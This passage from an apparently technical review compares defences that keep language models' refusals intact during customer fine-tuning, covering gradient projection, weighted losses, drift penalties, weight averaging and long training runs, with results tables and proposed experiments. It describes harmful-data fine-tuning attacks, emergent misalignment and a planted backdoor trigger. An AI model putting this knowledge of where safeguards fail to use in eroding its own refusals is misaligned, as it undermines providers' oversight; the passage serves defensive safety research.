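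|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | accuracy (%) | 47 | 55 | 52 | 60 |
| | harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | accuracy (%) | 61 | 65 | 64 | 73 |
| | harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | accuracy (%) | 74 | 75 | 75 | 81 |
| | harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

In all three models, the top half accounted for 0.12 points more harmfulness than the random half. It also accounted for three points more accuracy in the smallest model, one point more in the middle model and no more in the largest. These differences are so small that they may be noise, but they don't show that safety and mathematics are equally entangled in every model.

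Other researchers have built defences on the kind of subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues reject. *LoX* (2025) takes the top directions of the alignment update as its safety subspace, and its hypothesis is that fine-tuning does harm by counteracting them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, freeze the parts of each weight matrix that matter most on harmful prompts and restrict the adapter so that its output is zero for the activations those prompts produce. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three tasks, their method had a lower harmful score than AsFT (2.70 against 8.10) and higher accuracy (64.36 against 62.78). So better safety doesn't always come with worse task performance, though beating another defence is easier than matching undefended fine-tuning. Their adapter also starts from part of the existing weights instead of from zero, which may help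 it learn.

### Do the two findings contradict each other?

These findings mostly don't conflict, because they measure different things. Zhang, Ma and colleagues study the gradient of a refusal at one moment in training. Ponkshe and colleagues study the sum of thousands of steps, which can span many directions even if each step's safety gradient spans only a few, because those few directions change as the weights do. Sun and colleagues' reference directions became outdated within a single fine-tuning job for a similar reason. Removing a direction at every step also gives the model a chance to learn the task another way, whereas removing it from the finished update takes out something the rest of the update may rely on.

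The number of directions removed also differs. SPF removes ten, whereas the smallest fraction Ponkshe and colleagues remove, apart from a 1% setting, is a quarter, or 1,024 directions for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. SPF also reduced mathematics accuracy once it removed 100 or more directions, so the two papers' results agree for large subspaces. They disagree over whether a few directions belong mainly to safety, and SPF's results are better evidence on that question. Those results do not show that the directions stay the same, so Ponkshe and colleagues' case remains strong against methods that fix a safety subspace in advance.

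One experiment could test for both conflict and narrowness. Researchers would fine-tune one chat model on film reviews, mathematics, database queries and Dolly, once with LoRA and once with all the weights, and save checkpoints along the way. At each checkpoint they would compute g_task and g_safe on batches of several hundred examples, using both the cross-entropy and the KL safety loss. They would also compute a control gradient from short, repetitive replies unrelated to safety, such as polite thanks. Summing −η (g_task · g_safe) over the job, with the optimizer's actual steps in place of η g_task, would give the rise in safety loss that conflict predicts. If the prediction matched the measured rise, and the control loss didn't rise in the same way, harmless data would be pushing against safety.

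To test narrowness, they would repeat each job while removing the top 10, 20, 40 and 100 directions of g_safe at every step, then do the same with the control gradient and with random directions. If refusals survived only when the safety directions were removed, and this reduced accuracy no more than removing random directions did, a provider could project every customer's gradient with little loss of accuracy. If removing the control directions protected refusals just as well, SPF's benefit would come from holding back the model's most sensitive directions in general, not from anything specific to the single refusal it uses.

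## Does projection do more than a well-chosen weight?

SafeGrad's projected step is a weighted sum of the task and safety gradients, with a weight that changes from step to step. Supporters of projection nonetheless say that projection does something a weighted sum can't. Yi and colleagues argue that when the gradients conflict, a weighted sum forces a compromise that degrades safety. Zhang, Ma and colleagues argue that a fixed weight accounts for the magnitudes of the two losses but not the directions of their gradients.

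### Projection as a weight

When the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad's step is

g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe + λ g_safe

Collecting the terms in g_safe gives

g_task + [λ − (g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

The inner product is negative, so the weight in brackets is larger than λ. In the two-weight example, g_task = (3, −4) and g_safe = (0, 2), so the inner product is −8 and ‖g_safe‖² is 4. With λ = 1, the weight in brackets is 1 + 2 = 3, and (3, −4) + 3 × (0, 2) = (3, 2), the same step as before. The identity is exact, so it also holds with AdamW, which receives the same vector either way.

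The 2 in this example is the threshold from the discussion of mixed batches, the value λ must exceed for a step to lower the safety loss. SafeGrad computes this threshold at every step and adds λ to it. So a weighted sum degrades safety under conflict only at steps where its λ is below the threshold.

The extra weight also equals |cos| × ‖g_task‖/‖g_safe‖, so the effect of projection depends on the gradients' relative lengths as well as the cosine. At a cosine of −0.05, projection raises the safety weight from 1 to only 1.05 if the two gradients are equally long, which makes SafeGrad almost the same as a plain sum. If the customer's task gradient is fifty times as long as the safety gradient, the weight rises to 3.5.

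### The weight that each scheme uses

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling each task's gradient at every step. With more than two tasks, the scale factors are partly random because PCGrad projects in a random order.

Most schemes in this field add some multiple of a safety gradient to the customer's gradient. They differ in how they choose the multiple and where they measure the safety gradient. In the table, s stands for −(g_task · g_safe)/‖g_safe‖² and t for −(g_task · g_safe)/‖g_task‖². Both are positive when the gradients conflict. The last column applies each rule to the two-weight example, where s = 2 and t = 0.32. If a scheme also rescales g_task, the multiple is relative to the weight on g_task.

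| Scheme | Multiple of the safety gradient when the gradients conflict | Weights at which it is measured | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed batches | λ, fixed | current | 1 (with λ = 1) |
| Lisa, ignoring its penalty | safety steps / customer steps, on average | those reached during the safety block | 0.11 (100/900 split) |
| A-GEM | s | current | 2 |
| SafeGrad | λ + s | current | 3 (with λ = 1) |
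| PCGrad | (1 + s)/(1 + t) | current | 2.27 |
| NeuronGuard | 1 + s or 1/(1 + t), at random | current | 3 or 0.76 |
| Lagrange multiplier | rises after steps over the limit, falls after steps under it | current | depends on earlier steps |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's filter | s plus a term for the distance from the limit, never below 0 | current | 2 (exactly at the limit) |
| SPARD | enough to return to the limit, up to a cap | after the customer's step | 2 (starting at the limit), or 1 with the cap |
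| SPF | none | current | – |

The filter uses the gradient of its own ramp loss in place of g_safe. At the limit, the filter, A-GEM and SPARD without its cap all give the same answer. In SPARD, the customer's step raises the safety loss by 8η, and a correction of 8η/4 = 2η times g_safe brings it back down. The cap that Chen and colleagues use halves that correction.

SPARD also measures the safety loss after the customer's step, so it can catch a rise that the inner product didn't predict, for instance because AdamW rescaled the step. SafeGrad and the filter rely on the inner product's prediction.

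SPF doesn't fit the pattern. It adds no safety gradient, and in the earlier example with 2 × 2 blocks, no weight on the safety loss could produce its step. SPF removed the whole second row of G_task, [−4 5], but the second row of G_safe was [2 0], and no multiple of [2 0] equals [−4 5].

SPF is therefore the clearest case of a projection that does something a weight can't. After five passes over 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 1.9% with SPF and 25.4% with mixed batches. This comparison used a single mixed run, so it doesn't show that SPF would beat mixing at its best weight. The earlier sweep of weights by Zhang, Ma and colleagues doesn't show this either; it found that good weights are hard to find across tasks.

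### Where a moving weight leads

If training runs long enough, a fixed weight and SafeGrad's moving weight lead to different models. Training on a weighted sum stops where g_task = −λ g_safe, because the two terms cancel. SafeGrad doesn't stop there, because the projected g_task is perpendicular to g_safe and can't cancel λ g_safe. Gradients that don't conflict can't cancel either. With exact gradients and any positive λ, SafeGrad therefore keeps lowering the safety loss until g_safe is zero, whereas a weighted sum reaches that point only as λ grows without limit.

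In the one-weight model with L_safe = w²/2 and L_task = (w − 1)²/2, a weighted sum with λ = 1 ends at w = 0.5. SafeGrad starts at w = 0, takes one step towards the customer's optimum, detects a conflict, and then drifts back to 0, so it never learns the task, whatever the value of λ.

In a language model, by contrast, many different settings of the weights probably fit a hundred safety examples almost perfectly, and some of those also perform well on the customer's task. If so, SafeGrad can put safety first and lose little accuracy. But its λ would then mostly set how fast the model returns to safety and have little effect on the balance between the two losses. That would make λ a poor control for a provider willing to accept a little more harm for a little more accuracy.

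SafeGrad's weight also adapts to each customer. If a second customer's gradient is ten times as long, (30, −40), the threshold rises from 2 to 20 and SafeGrad's weight rises from 3 to 21, with no change to λ. A provider that fixed the weight at 21 for everyone would give the first customer a step of (3, 38), which is almost entirely safety training.

Noise biases this adaptation toward safety. If the cosine swings between 0.02 and −0.02 with no consistent conflict, the rule adds safety weight at the negative steps and never subtracts any at the positive ones. With a customer gradient fifty times as long as the safety gradient, the average weight would be 1.5 instead of 1. An honest customer would therefore get somewhat more safety training than λ suggests, and SafeGrad would be a little safer than a plain sum with the same λ for reasons unrelated to conflict.

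### The same dispute in multi-task learning

Multi-task learning researchers have debated whether projection does more than a well-chosen weight since Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad in 2020. As Kurin and colleagues summarize it, Yu and colleagues argue that training slows down badly when the gradients conflict, their lengths differ greatly, and the summed loss curves sharply along its own gradient, all at once. PCGrad targets the conflict between gradients.

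Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with the plain sum of the losses, with every weight left at 1 and not tuned. When training with the plain sum, they used ordinary single-task techniques such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping. On three image benchmarks and a set of simulated robot tasks, no method consistently beat the plain sum. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the largest robot benchmark, with 50 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad. They suggest that the specialized methods work partly by preventing overfitting, which the ordinary techniques also do. They don't rule out settings in which the plain sum does worse.

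Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead. They trained small models to translate English into French and one other language. For each pair of target languages, they trained 54 models, combining nine mixtures of the two languages with six learning rates, to trace the trade-off frontier that weighted sums can reach. PCGrad and the other multi-task methods matched that frontier but did not improve on it. In most runs, the weights these methods assigned barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like a sum with fixed weights. When the second language was Romanian, which had little training data, a weighted sum with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 beat all of them on held-out text.

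Xin and colleagues attribute many of the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. Searching only three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so repeating a run with new seeds can't show that a new method is better.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) again reports that uniform weights often match the gradient-based methods, and that tuning the weights takes more compute as the number of tasks grows. On the other side, *PSMGD* (2024) argues that fixed weights can improve some objectives while worsening others, but acknowledges that gradient manipulation adds computation to each step. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that equal weights can leave some tasks poorly served, and describes the balancing methods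 as ways to adjust the weights during training. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), a software library with 21 of these algorithms, likewise expresses the typical update as a weighted sum of task gradients.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how much training it takes to find the weights. *AutoScale* (2025) calls this the main open problem for weighted sums, because existing searches need several training runs, and proposes a way to find the weights in one. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) averaged the weights that a specialized optimizer had produced and trained again with the averages held fixed. The fixed weights performed competitively but were less stable.

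It is uncertain how far this carries over to a provider. Xin and colleagues trained models from scratch, and both translation losses stayed well above zero. A provider starts from a model whose safety loss is close to its minimum, so the safety gradient g_safe can be very small at first and grow many times larger as refusals weaken. SafeGrad's implied weight could then vary widely, whereas PCGrad's barely changed in those experiments. Another difference is that every task in multi-task learning is worth learning, but part of a hostile customer's loss should stay high.

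The provider's tuning problem is also different. With only two losses, the provider has one weight to tune, but it has to tune that weight again for every customer. Xin and colleagues accept that a specialized method is useful if it reliably finds better points on the frontier with little tuning, even if it never improves on the frontier itself. SafeGrad could be useful in this way.

### What SafeGrad's own tests separate

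SafeGrad differs from mixed batches in three ways: it gives the safety data more weight, uses a KL loss against the original model, and applies gradient projection. The table includes four runs from Yi and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-4B with SST-2, where a fifth of the data was harmful, and adds the two runs that would complete the comparison.

| Run | Safety loss | Weight λ | Projection | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
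|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 0 | no | 54.1 | 94.38 |
| Mixed batches | cross-entropy | about 0.1, by example count | no | 32.7 | 93.81 |
| SafeGrad, cross-entropy | cross-entropy | 1 | yes | 11.7 | 93.69 |
| SafeGrad, KL | KL | 1 | yes | 4.4 | 93.46 |
| Weighted sum, cross-entropy | cross-entropy | 1 | no | not run | not run |
| Weighted sum, KL | KL | 1 | no | not run | not run |

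Changing the loss from cross-entropy to KL accounts for 7.3 points. The 21-point gap between mixed batches and the cross-entropy version of SafeGrad could come from projection, the larger weight on safety data, or both. The mixed run pools 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples, so over ten passes the model sees 1,000 safety examples, counting repeats. SafeGrad takes a separate safety batch at every step. If that batch also has ten examples, the model would see about 10,000 in a job of the same length. At this harmful ratio, the mixed run trains on one refusal for every two harmful answers, while SafeGrad would train on about five refusals for every harmful answer.

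With very little safety data, the choice of loss matters more than projection. Yi and colleagues repeated the test with 10% harmful data and different numbers of safety examples. With only ten, SafeGrad's harmful score was 31.5 with cross-entropy and 4.6 with the KL loss. Mixed batches with 100 safety examples and no projection scored 16.7 at the same harmful ratio, so projection didn't make up for computing the cross-entropy loss from only ten written refusals. With the KL loss, scores were 3.5 to 3.9 for 20 to 200 examples, so ten times as much data made no clear difference.

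The weight made hardly any difference either. Raising λ from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score from 4.4 to 3.4, a difference of ten answers on 1,000 test prompts, which chance could easily produce. Accuracy fell from 93.92 to 92.78, a difference of about ten film reviews. Yi and colleagues read the sweep as a trade-off between safety and the task. The sweep also fits the argument above that any positive λ eventually leads SafeGrad to the same place.

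The end of that sweep partly makes up for the missing runs. At λ = 100, a plain weighted sum would also keep the safety loss very close to its minimum. In the one-weight model it ends at w = 0.01, compared with 0 for SafeGrad, so projection can add little. A plain sum with the KL loss and a large weight would therefore probably match SafeGrad's harmful score on this test. Its effect on accuracy is less clear, but the sweep suggests a drop of about a point on SST-2, and the drop could be larger on a harder task.

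### The missing control

None of the papers compared above tests a weighted sum without projection that uses SafeGrad's KL loss and a full safety batch at every step, so we can't separate the effect of projection from the effects of the loss and the weight. The closest comparison is Entesari and Fazlyab's, between their filter and a Lagrange multiplier, which is an adaptive weight without projection. The filter had the lower harmful score on news items and mathematics, and the two scored about the same on film reviews. Both methods used the ramp loss, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about SafeGrad.

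The control would be simple to run. Researchers would keep Yi and colleagues' models, data and batch sizes, drop the projection, and sweep λ from 0.5 to 100 with each of the two losses. They would also run SafeGrad over the same range of λ and plot harmful score against accuracy for both methods. They would tune the learning rate for each method to avoid the problem that Xin and colleagues found. They would need GSM8K as well as SST-2, because film reviews leave almost no room for accuracy to fall. If SafeGrad's points lay on the weighted sums' curve, projection would be a way of finding a good weight. If they lay beyond it, projection would be reaching a trade-off between safety and accuracy that no fixed weight can.

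In a second test, the trainer would use the identity to record SafeGrad's weight at every step, then train again from the start with the weight fixed at its average, as in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*. If the second run did as well, the step-by-step changes in the weight wouldn't matter. Using one customer's average weight for other customers' jobs would then show how much a provider gains from adapting the weight to each customer.

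Saving compute isn't a strong reason to prefer the plain sum, because a weighted sum with the same loss and the same safety batches would have most of SafeGrad's overhead. The large slowdowns that Kurin and colleagues measured came from benchmarks with dozens of tasks. On a two-task benchmark, PCGrad took only about 30% longer than the plain sum.

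## Is safety kept by the safety data or by staying near the starting weights?

A provider could drop the safety data and instead keep the fine-tuned model close to the starting model, for example with a distance penalty or a small learning rate. Lisa combines this approach with safety data, and Huang and colleagues also tested each part alone. The table averages their SST-2 results over customer files with 0% to 30% harmful data.

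| Run | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.3 | 95.3 |
| Alternation, no penalty | 46.1 | 95.2 |
| Penalty, no safety data | 32.5 | 87.0 |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.6 | 94.8 |

The penalty alone cut the harmful score by 15.8 points, and the safety data alone cut it by 2.2. Adding safety data to the penalty raised the harmful score by 7.1 points and accuracy by 7.7. These results suggest that staying near the starting weights provides most of the safety, while the safety data lets the model learn more of the task.

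### What the ablation changes

The penalty's reference point probably explains the result, since training on refusals is unlikely to make a model more harmful. Huang and colleagues say the penalty alone holds the weights near their starting point. In full Lisa, the reference point moves at every switch, so the model can move much further from its starting weights over 20 cycles.

The one-weight model from the discussion of alternation gives the same ordering. With μ = 1 and the reference fixed at the safe starting point, training ends at w = 0.5, with a safety loss of 0.125 and a task loss of 0.125. Lisa ends at 0.667, with losses of 0.222 and 0.056, and alternation without a penalty ends at 1, with losses of 0.5 and 0. If the reference moved but there were no safety data, successive cycles would end at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, approaching 1. So the moving reference lets the model learn more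 of the task, and the safety data keeps it from reaching the customer's optimum.

The ablation also gave the safety data only a tenth of the steps. Alternation without a distance penalty was safer than default Lisa when nine-tenths of the steps went to safety data, and SafeGrad cut Gemma's harmful score sharply without such a penalty. With enough weight, safety data can account for most of the safety that is kept.

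SST-2 also understates how much staying near the starting weights can hurt task accuracy, because a model can learn to label film reviews without moving far. On GSM8K, using the penalty without safety data left Llama-2-7B at 4.2% accuracy, about the same as before fine-tuning (4.3%), while undefended fine-tuning reached 22.1%.

### Restraint at the wrong scale

Huang and colleagues also tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from continual learning that holds important weights more tightly than others. Its penalty is

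(c/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,₀)²

where θᵢ,₀ is the starting value of weight i, c sets the overall strength, and Fᵢ is an estimate of the weight's importance to the earlier task, usually the average squared gradient of the earlier loss.

EWC did badly on both measures. Averaged over the same files, its harmful score was 42.9, well above the starting model's 34.0, and its accuracy was 18.2%. Accuracy was 45.2% on the clean file and between 8.7% and 13.9% on the files with harmful data. Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so the model must often have failed to give either label.

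The most likely cause is that squaring the gradients exaggerates the differences between weights. If one weight's typical gradient is 0.1 and another's is 0.001, their importance scores differ by a factor of 10,000, so a c large enough to keep the second weight near its starting value penalizes changes to the first 10,000 times as strongly. AdamW makes this worse because it rescales each weight's step by the recent size of the whole gradient, including the penalty. Where the penalty's gradient is a hundred times the task's, the task contributes about 1% of the step. The heavily penalized weights then can't learn the task, while the lightly penalized ones can still learn harmful answers.

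This result comes from one setting of a competing method, and a sweep of c like the one for μ might have found a better setting. Still, it shows that a restraint on fine-tuning can remove nearly all of its benefit to the customer without keeping the model safe.

### Tightening the restraint when the data looks risky

A fixed restraint treats every customer example alike. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust it as training goes on. Their loss is

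(1 − β) L_task + β L_KL, with β = 0.1 + 0.8s

where s is a risk score between 0 and 1. L_KL is the same kind of loss as SafeGrad's KL loss, but Goel and colleagues measure it on the customer's own examples instead of the provider's safety prompts. Relative to the task loss, the weight on the penalty runs from 0.11 when s is 0 to 9 when s is 1.

They tested two sources for s. One is a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations after the prompt and before any answer. The other is a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, which rates the generated answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The two gave similar results. Neither requires adding refusals to the customer's fine-tuning job, though training the classifier takes labelled harmful and harmless prompts.

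Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca with 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 9% harmful data, and on GSM8K with no harmful data. Their main baseline was constrained SFT, whose fixed constraint is strongest on the first few tokens of each answer. The table averages results over the models and harmful-data ratios.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Constrained SFT | Adaptive penalty |
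|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, Alpaca with harmful data (%) | 3.9 | 83.2 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Win rate on Alpaca prompts | – | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Attack success rate, harmless GSM8K (%) | 3.9 | 16.1 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | 78.5 | 68.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

In the 25 Alpaca runs, the adaptive penalty kept the attack success rate between 1% and 9% and lowered the win rate by about two points. A penalty without refusal examples can evidently limit the effect of a small share of harmful data while the model learns general instructions.

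The benefit of adapting the penalty is less clear. With training data that was all harmful, a fixed β of 0.9 gave attack success rates of 9.3% and 6.7% on two of the models, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% for the adaptive version. A fixed β should do worse on mixed data, where it would also limit learning from the harmless examples, but the mixed-data tests compare the adaptive penalty with constrained SFT instead. For Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, constrained SFT's attack success rate is exactly 4.00 points above the adaptive penalty's in 14 of 15 cases. Separate training runs would very rarely produce such a regular gap, so the difference needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

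The adaptive penalty protects poorly when the fine-tuning data is harmless mathematics. With the penalty, the attack success rate still rose from 1.4% to 19.0% for Phi-3.5-mini and from 4.1% to 11.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mathematics problems get low risk scores, so β stays near its minimum, and the penalty is weakest for customers whose data erodes refusals without looking harmful. GSM8K is also a poor test of learning here, because undefended fine-tuning lowered accuracy in four of the five models. Staying closer to the starting weights helped accuracy simply because the starting model was better.

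Restraint does have one advantage over safety data. A provider can't write refusals for a secret trigger that it doesn't know about, but a penalty computed on the customer's examples covers the ones that contain the trigger. When Goel and colleagues planted a trigger, it worked on more than 90% of harmful prompts in four of the undefended models and on 4% to 18% with the adaptive penalty. (The fifth model, Phi-3.5-mini, barely learned the trigger.)

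### Drift penalties against interleaved examples

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) directly compared restraining the model with adding data. They studied a different kind of damage, emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice, then asked the resulting models general questions.

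Two of their defences penalize drift, one in the model's predictions on the customer's data (with a KL term) and the other in its internal activations. A third interleaves extra examples amounting to 5% of the customer's data. These are ordinary, helpful answers to harmless requests, not refusals. One version uses a random sample. Another uses answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and it excludes refusals because including them had made the fine-tuned models less coherent.

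All figures in the table are percentages, and the first two columns are averages over the four kinds of bad data. The table leaves out two other defences. Both push the model towards bad behaviour during training, one through its activations and the other through its system prompt, so that training shifts the weights less towards that behaviour.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained domain | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese questions |
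|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Activation penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Random ordinary examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high score in the second column as a success because it means the model learned what the customer's data trained it to do. A provider might not want that, but the column still shows how much each defence interferes with a narrow task. The KL penalty nearly halved the score, and the interleaved examples left it unchanged.

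These results go against the obvious reading of the Lisa ablation. A small amount of good data prevented about as much damage as the best penalty, without restraining the weights. The type of threat probably explains the difference. Here the customer's data never contradicts the added examples, and the broad misbehaviour is a side effect that a few examples of normal behaviour can prevent. When the customer's data contains compliant answers to harmful requests, it contradicts the refusals, and a little safety data is not enough, as Chen and colleagues found when they mixed in 3%.

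The arithmetic column shows that a restraint can stop a model from learning a new task. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the usual symbols change meaning, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. The column averages three such versions. With the KL penalty, the model learned none of them, though it had no trouble when the symbols kept their normal meanings. The same penalty slightly improved the score on Faroese, a language the model had seen little of. The new arithmetic required the model to replace answers it gave with high confidence, while Faroese added to what it could do.

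The failure to learn is more complete than a penalty of the stated strength should cause. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct answer a probability of 0.001 and the old answer 0.999. Minimizing cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the KL term, the setting that Kaczér and colleagues used, would still raise the new answer to about 0.97. Perhaps the trainer summed the KL term over an answer's tokens but averaged the cross-entropy, which would make the penalty many times stronger than 0.1. If so, the penalty was too strong, as with EWC, and a weaker one might have allowed the model to learn. The activation penalty seems to have been too weak, since it changed almost nothing.

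Most of these scores come from single runs, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports surprising variance in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. The gap between 1.0 and 2.2 may therefore be noise, but 18.8 is too far from both to dismiss as noise.

### Learning rate and weight averaging

A provider can also restrain a model during fine-tuning without changing the loss. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage attributed to harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches into one step. Better settings cut the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62%. In one comparison, lowering the learning rate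 from 0.00005 to 0.00002 cut it from 15.56% to 8.56% at a similar level of general ability.

Distance from the starting weights explains at least part of this. One pass over 15,000 examples takes about 940 steps with batches of 16 and about 230 with batches of 64. At a learning rate of 0.00002, AdamW can move a weight by at most about 0.019 with the smaller batches and 0.005 with the larger ones. Larger batches also give less noisy gradients. Kim and colleagues trained the gentler settings for more passes, to check that the models weren't safer only because they had learned less.

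Their own method averages the weights over the course of training:

θ_avg ← m θ_avg + (1 − m) θ

Here θ is the model in training, θ_avg starts as the original model, and m is a number just below 1. The customer gets θ_avg. After T steps, the original weights make up a share mᵀ of it, which is 37% for m = 0.999 and 1,000 steps. Averaging brought the attack success rate down to about 2.7% with no safety data. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) treats the influence of old weights as a defect that makes the averaged model trail behind ordinary training, and proposes a correction that removes it. For a provider that relies on averaging for safety, the lag is probably part of the protection.

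These tests use only harmless data, so they don't show that a small learning rate or averaging would stop an attacker. Kim and colleagues also measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which favours staying near the starting weights because it tests general instruction-following, a skill the original chat model was already trained for. It doesn't measure whether the model has learned a customer's unusual task. Still, these defences are easier to try than any other, and when harmless fine-tuning damages a model, a provider should rule out a high learning rate before blaming gradient conflict.

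### Which tasks restraint can serve

Staying near the starting weights without using safety data suits customers whose tasks are close to what the model already does, such as writing in a house style, following a fixed output format, simple classification or general instruction-following. This method can't make the model safer than it was at the start, so the provider needs a starting model that already refuses harmful requests well. Even on these tasks, a penalty strong enough to stop a determined attacker may reduce accuracy somewhat, as it did on film reviews, where accuracy was 87%.

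Limiting how far the weights move works badly when the task requires a large change. *AsFT* restricts the direction of movement instead, which should help in principle, but in Entesari and Fazlyab's GSM8K test it left Qwen-3.5-4B less accurate than before fine-tuning.

A distance penalty restricts unusual but harmless changes as well as harmful ones. A model that refuses harmful requests and knows ordinary arithmetic is very unlikely to explain how to make a weapon or to solve a sum as if plus meant multiply, so the KL penalty discourages both. Distinguishing them requires information about which changes are harmful. Safety data and a risk classifier trained on harmful prompts both provide this information, so a customer whose task is far from the model's existing behaviour needs one or the other.

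## Does the protection last through long fine-tuning?

A customer with a hard task may need many passes over the data. If a defence allows a little damage at each step, the damage grows with the length of the job, so a test after a few passes will make the defence look better than it is.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained three chat models for 5, 10 and 20 passes on 100 harmful examples, on mathematics problems and on database queries. The table gives the attack success rate (%) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning. DeepAlign is a defence that limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of each answer.

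| Customer data | Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | none | 95.5 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| | mixing | 25.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| | Lisa | 12.0 | 26.5 | 55.8 |
| | DeepAlign | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.4 |
| Mathematics | none | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| | mixing | 4.5 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| | Lisa | 4.2 | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| | DeepAlign | 2.9 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| Database queries | none | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
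| | mixing | 20.0 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| | Lisa | 14.8 | 21.2 | 32.4 |
| | DeepAlign | 10.8 | 16.0 | 25.0 |

The rates rise less on the harmless data, but the protection fades there too. On mathematics, mixing prevented 51% of the damage after five passes and 8% after twenty, while Lisa prevented 56% and 20%. Every defence in the table also got worse with each increase in training length on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

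With batches of 64, twenty passes take only 40 steps on the 100 harmful examples, compared with about 2,300 on the mathematics data and about 24,000 on the queries. The harmful runs therefore test repeated exposure to a small file more than they test long fine-tuning.

Length also mattered in other papers' experiments. *Antidote* (2024), from Lisa's lead author, reports that Lisa and three other defences tended to have higher harmful scores with more passes or a larger learning rate. Yi and colleagues found that the harmful score stayed low during training when 5% of the customer's data was harmful but climbed steadily at 25%. At least one defence, *Antibody* (2026), is an exception. It changes both the provider's safety training and the weight on each customer example, and its harmful score stayed below 10% from 10 passes to 100.

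Entesari and Fazlyab used 20 passes over the data in all their comparisons. Lisa may have done poorly there partly because they set its proximal strength μ to 0.01, a hundredth of the default. In the sweep by Huang and colleagues, that value protected the model no better than using no penalty.

### SPF's results

SPF projects the customer's gradient away from the main directions of the gradient of a single refusal whenever the two conflict. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after five passes of fine-tuning with SPF.

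| Customer data | Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| Harmful examples | none | 95.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| | SPF | 1.9 | 24.0 | 12.4 |
| Mathematics | none | 7.6 | 29.4 | 14.5 |
| | SPF | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Database queries | none | 28.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| | SPF | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

On harmful data, SPF kept each model within half a point of where it started. In a harder test, Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama for five passes on mathematics and harmful examples together. The attack success rate was 97.4% with no defence, 29.4% with mixing, 12.6% with Lisa and 0.0% with SPF. Accuracy on the mathematics was 84.9% with no defence, 82.7% with mixing, 83.2% with Lisa and 84.7% with SPF.

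Zhang, Ma and colleagues present the longer runs as curves. According to their description, SPF's attack success rate quickly approaches zero on all three kinds of data, and Llama's mathematics accuracy stays above 84% throughout. An attack success rate near zero would continue the table's trend for the harmless data, but it is harder to believe for the harmful data. Mistral's rate was still 24.0% after five passes, so to approach zero, the model would have had to become much safer during another 30 steps on harmful examples. SPF leaves a step unchanged only if it doesn't conflict with the refusal, and they found that harmful data strongly opposes refusals. Someone else should repeat the long harmful runs before a provider relies on them.

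### Why a model can end up safer than it started

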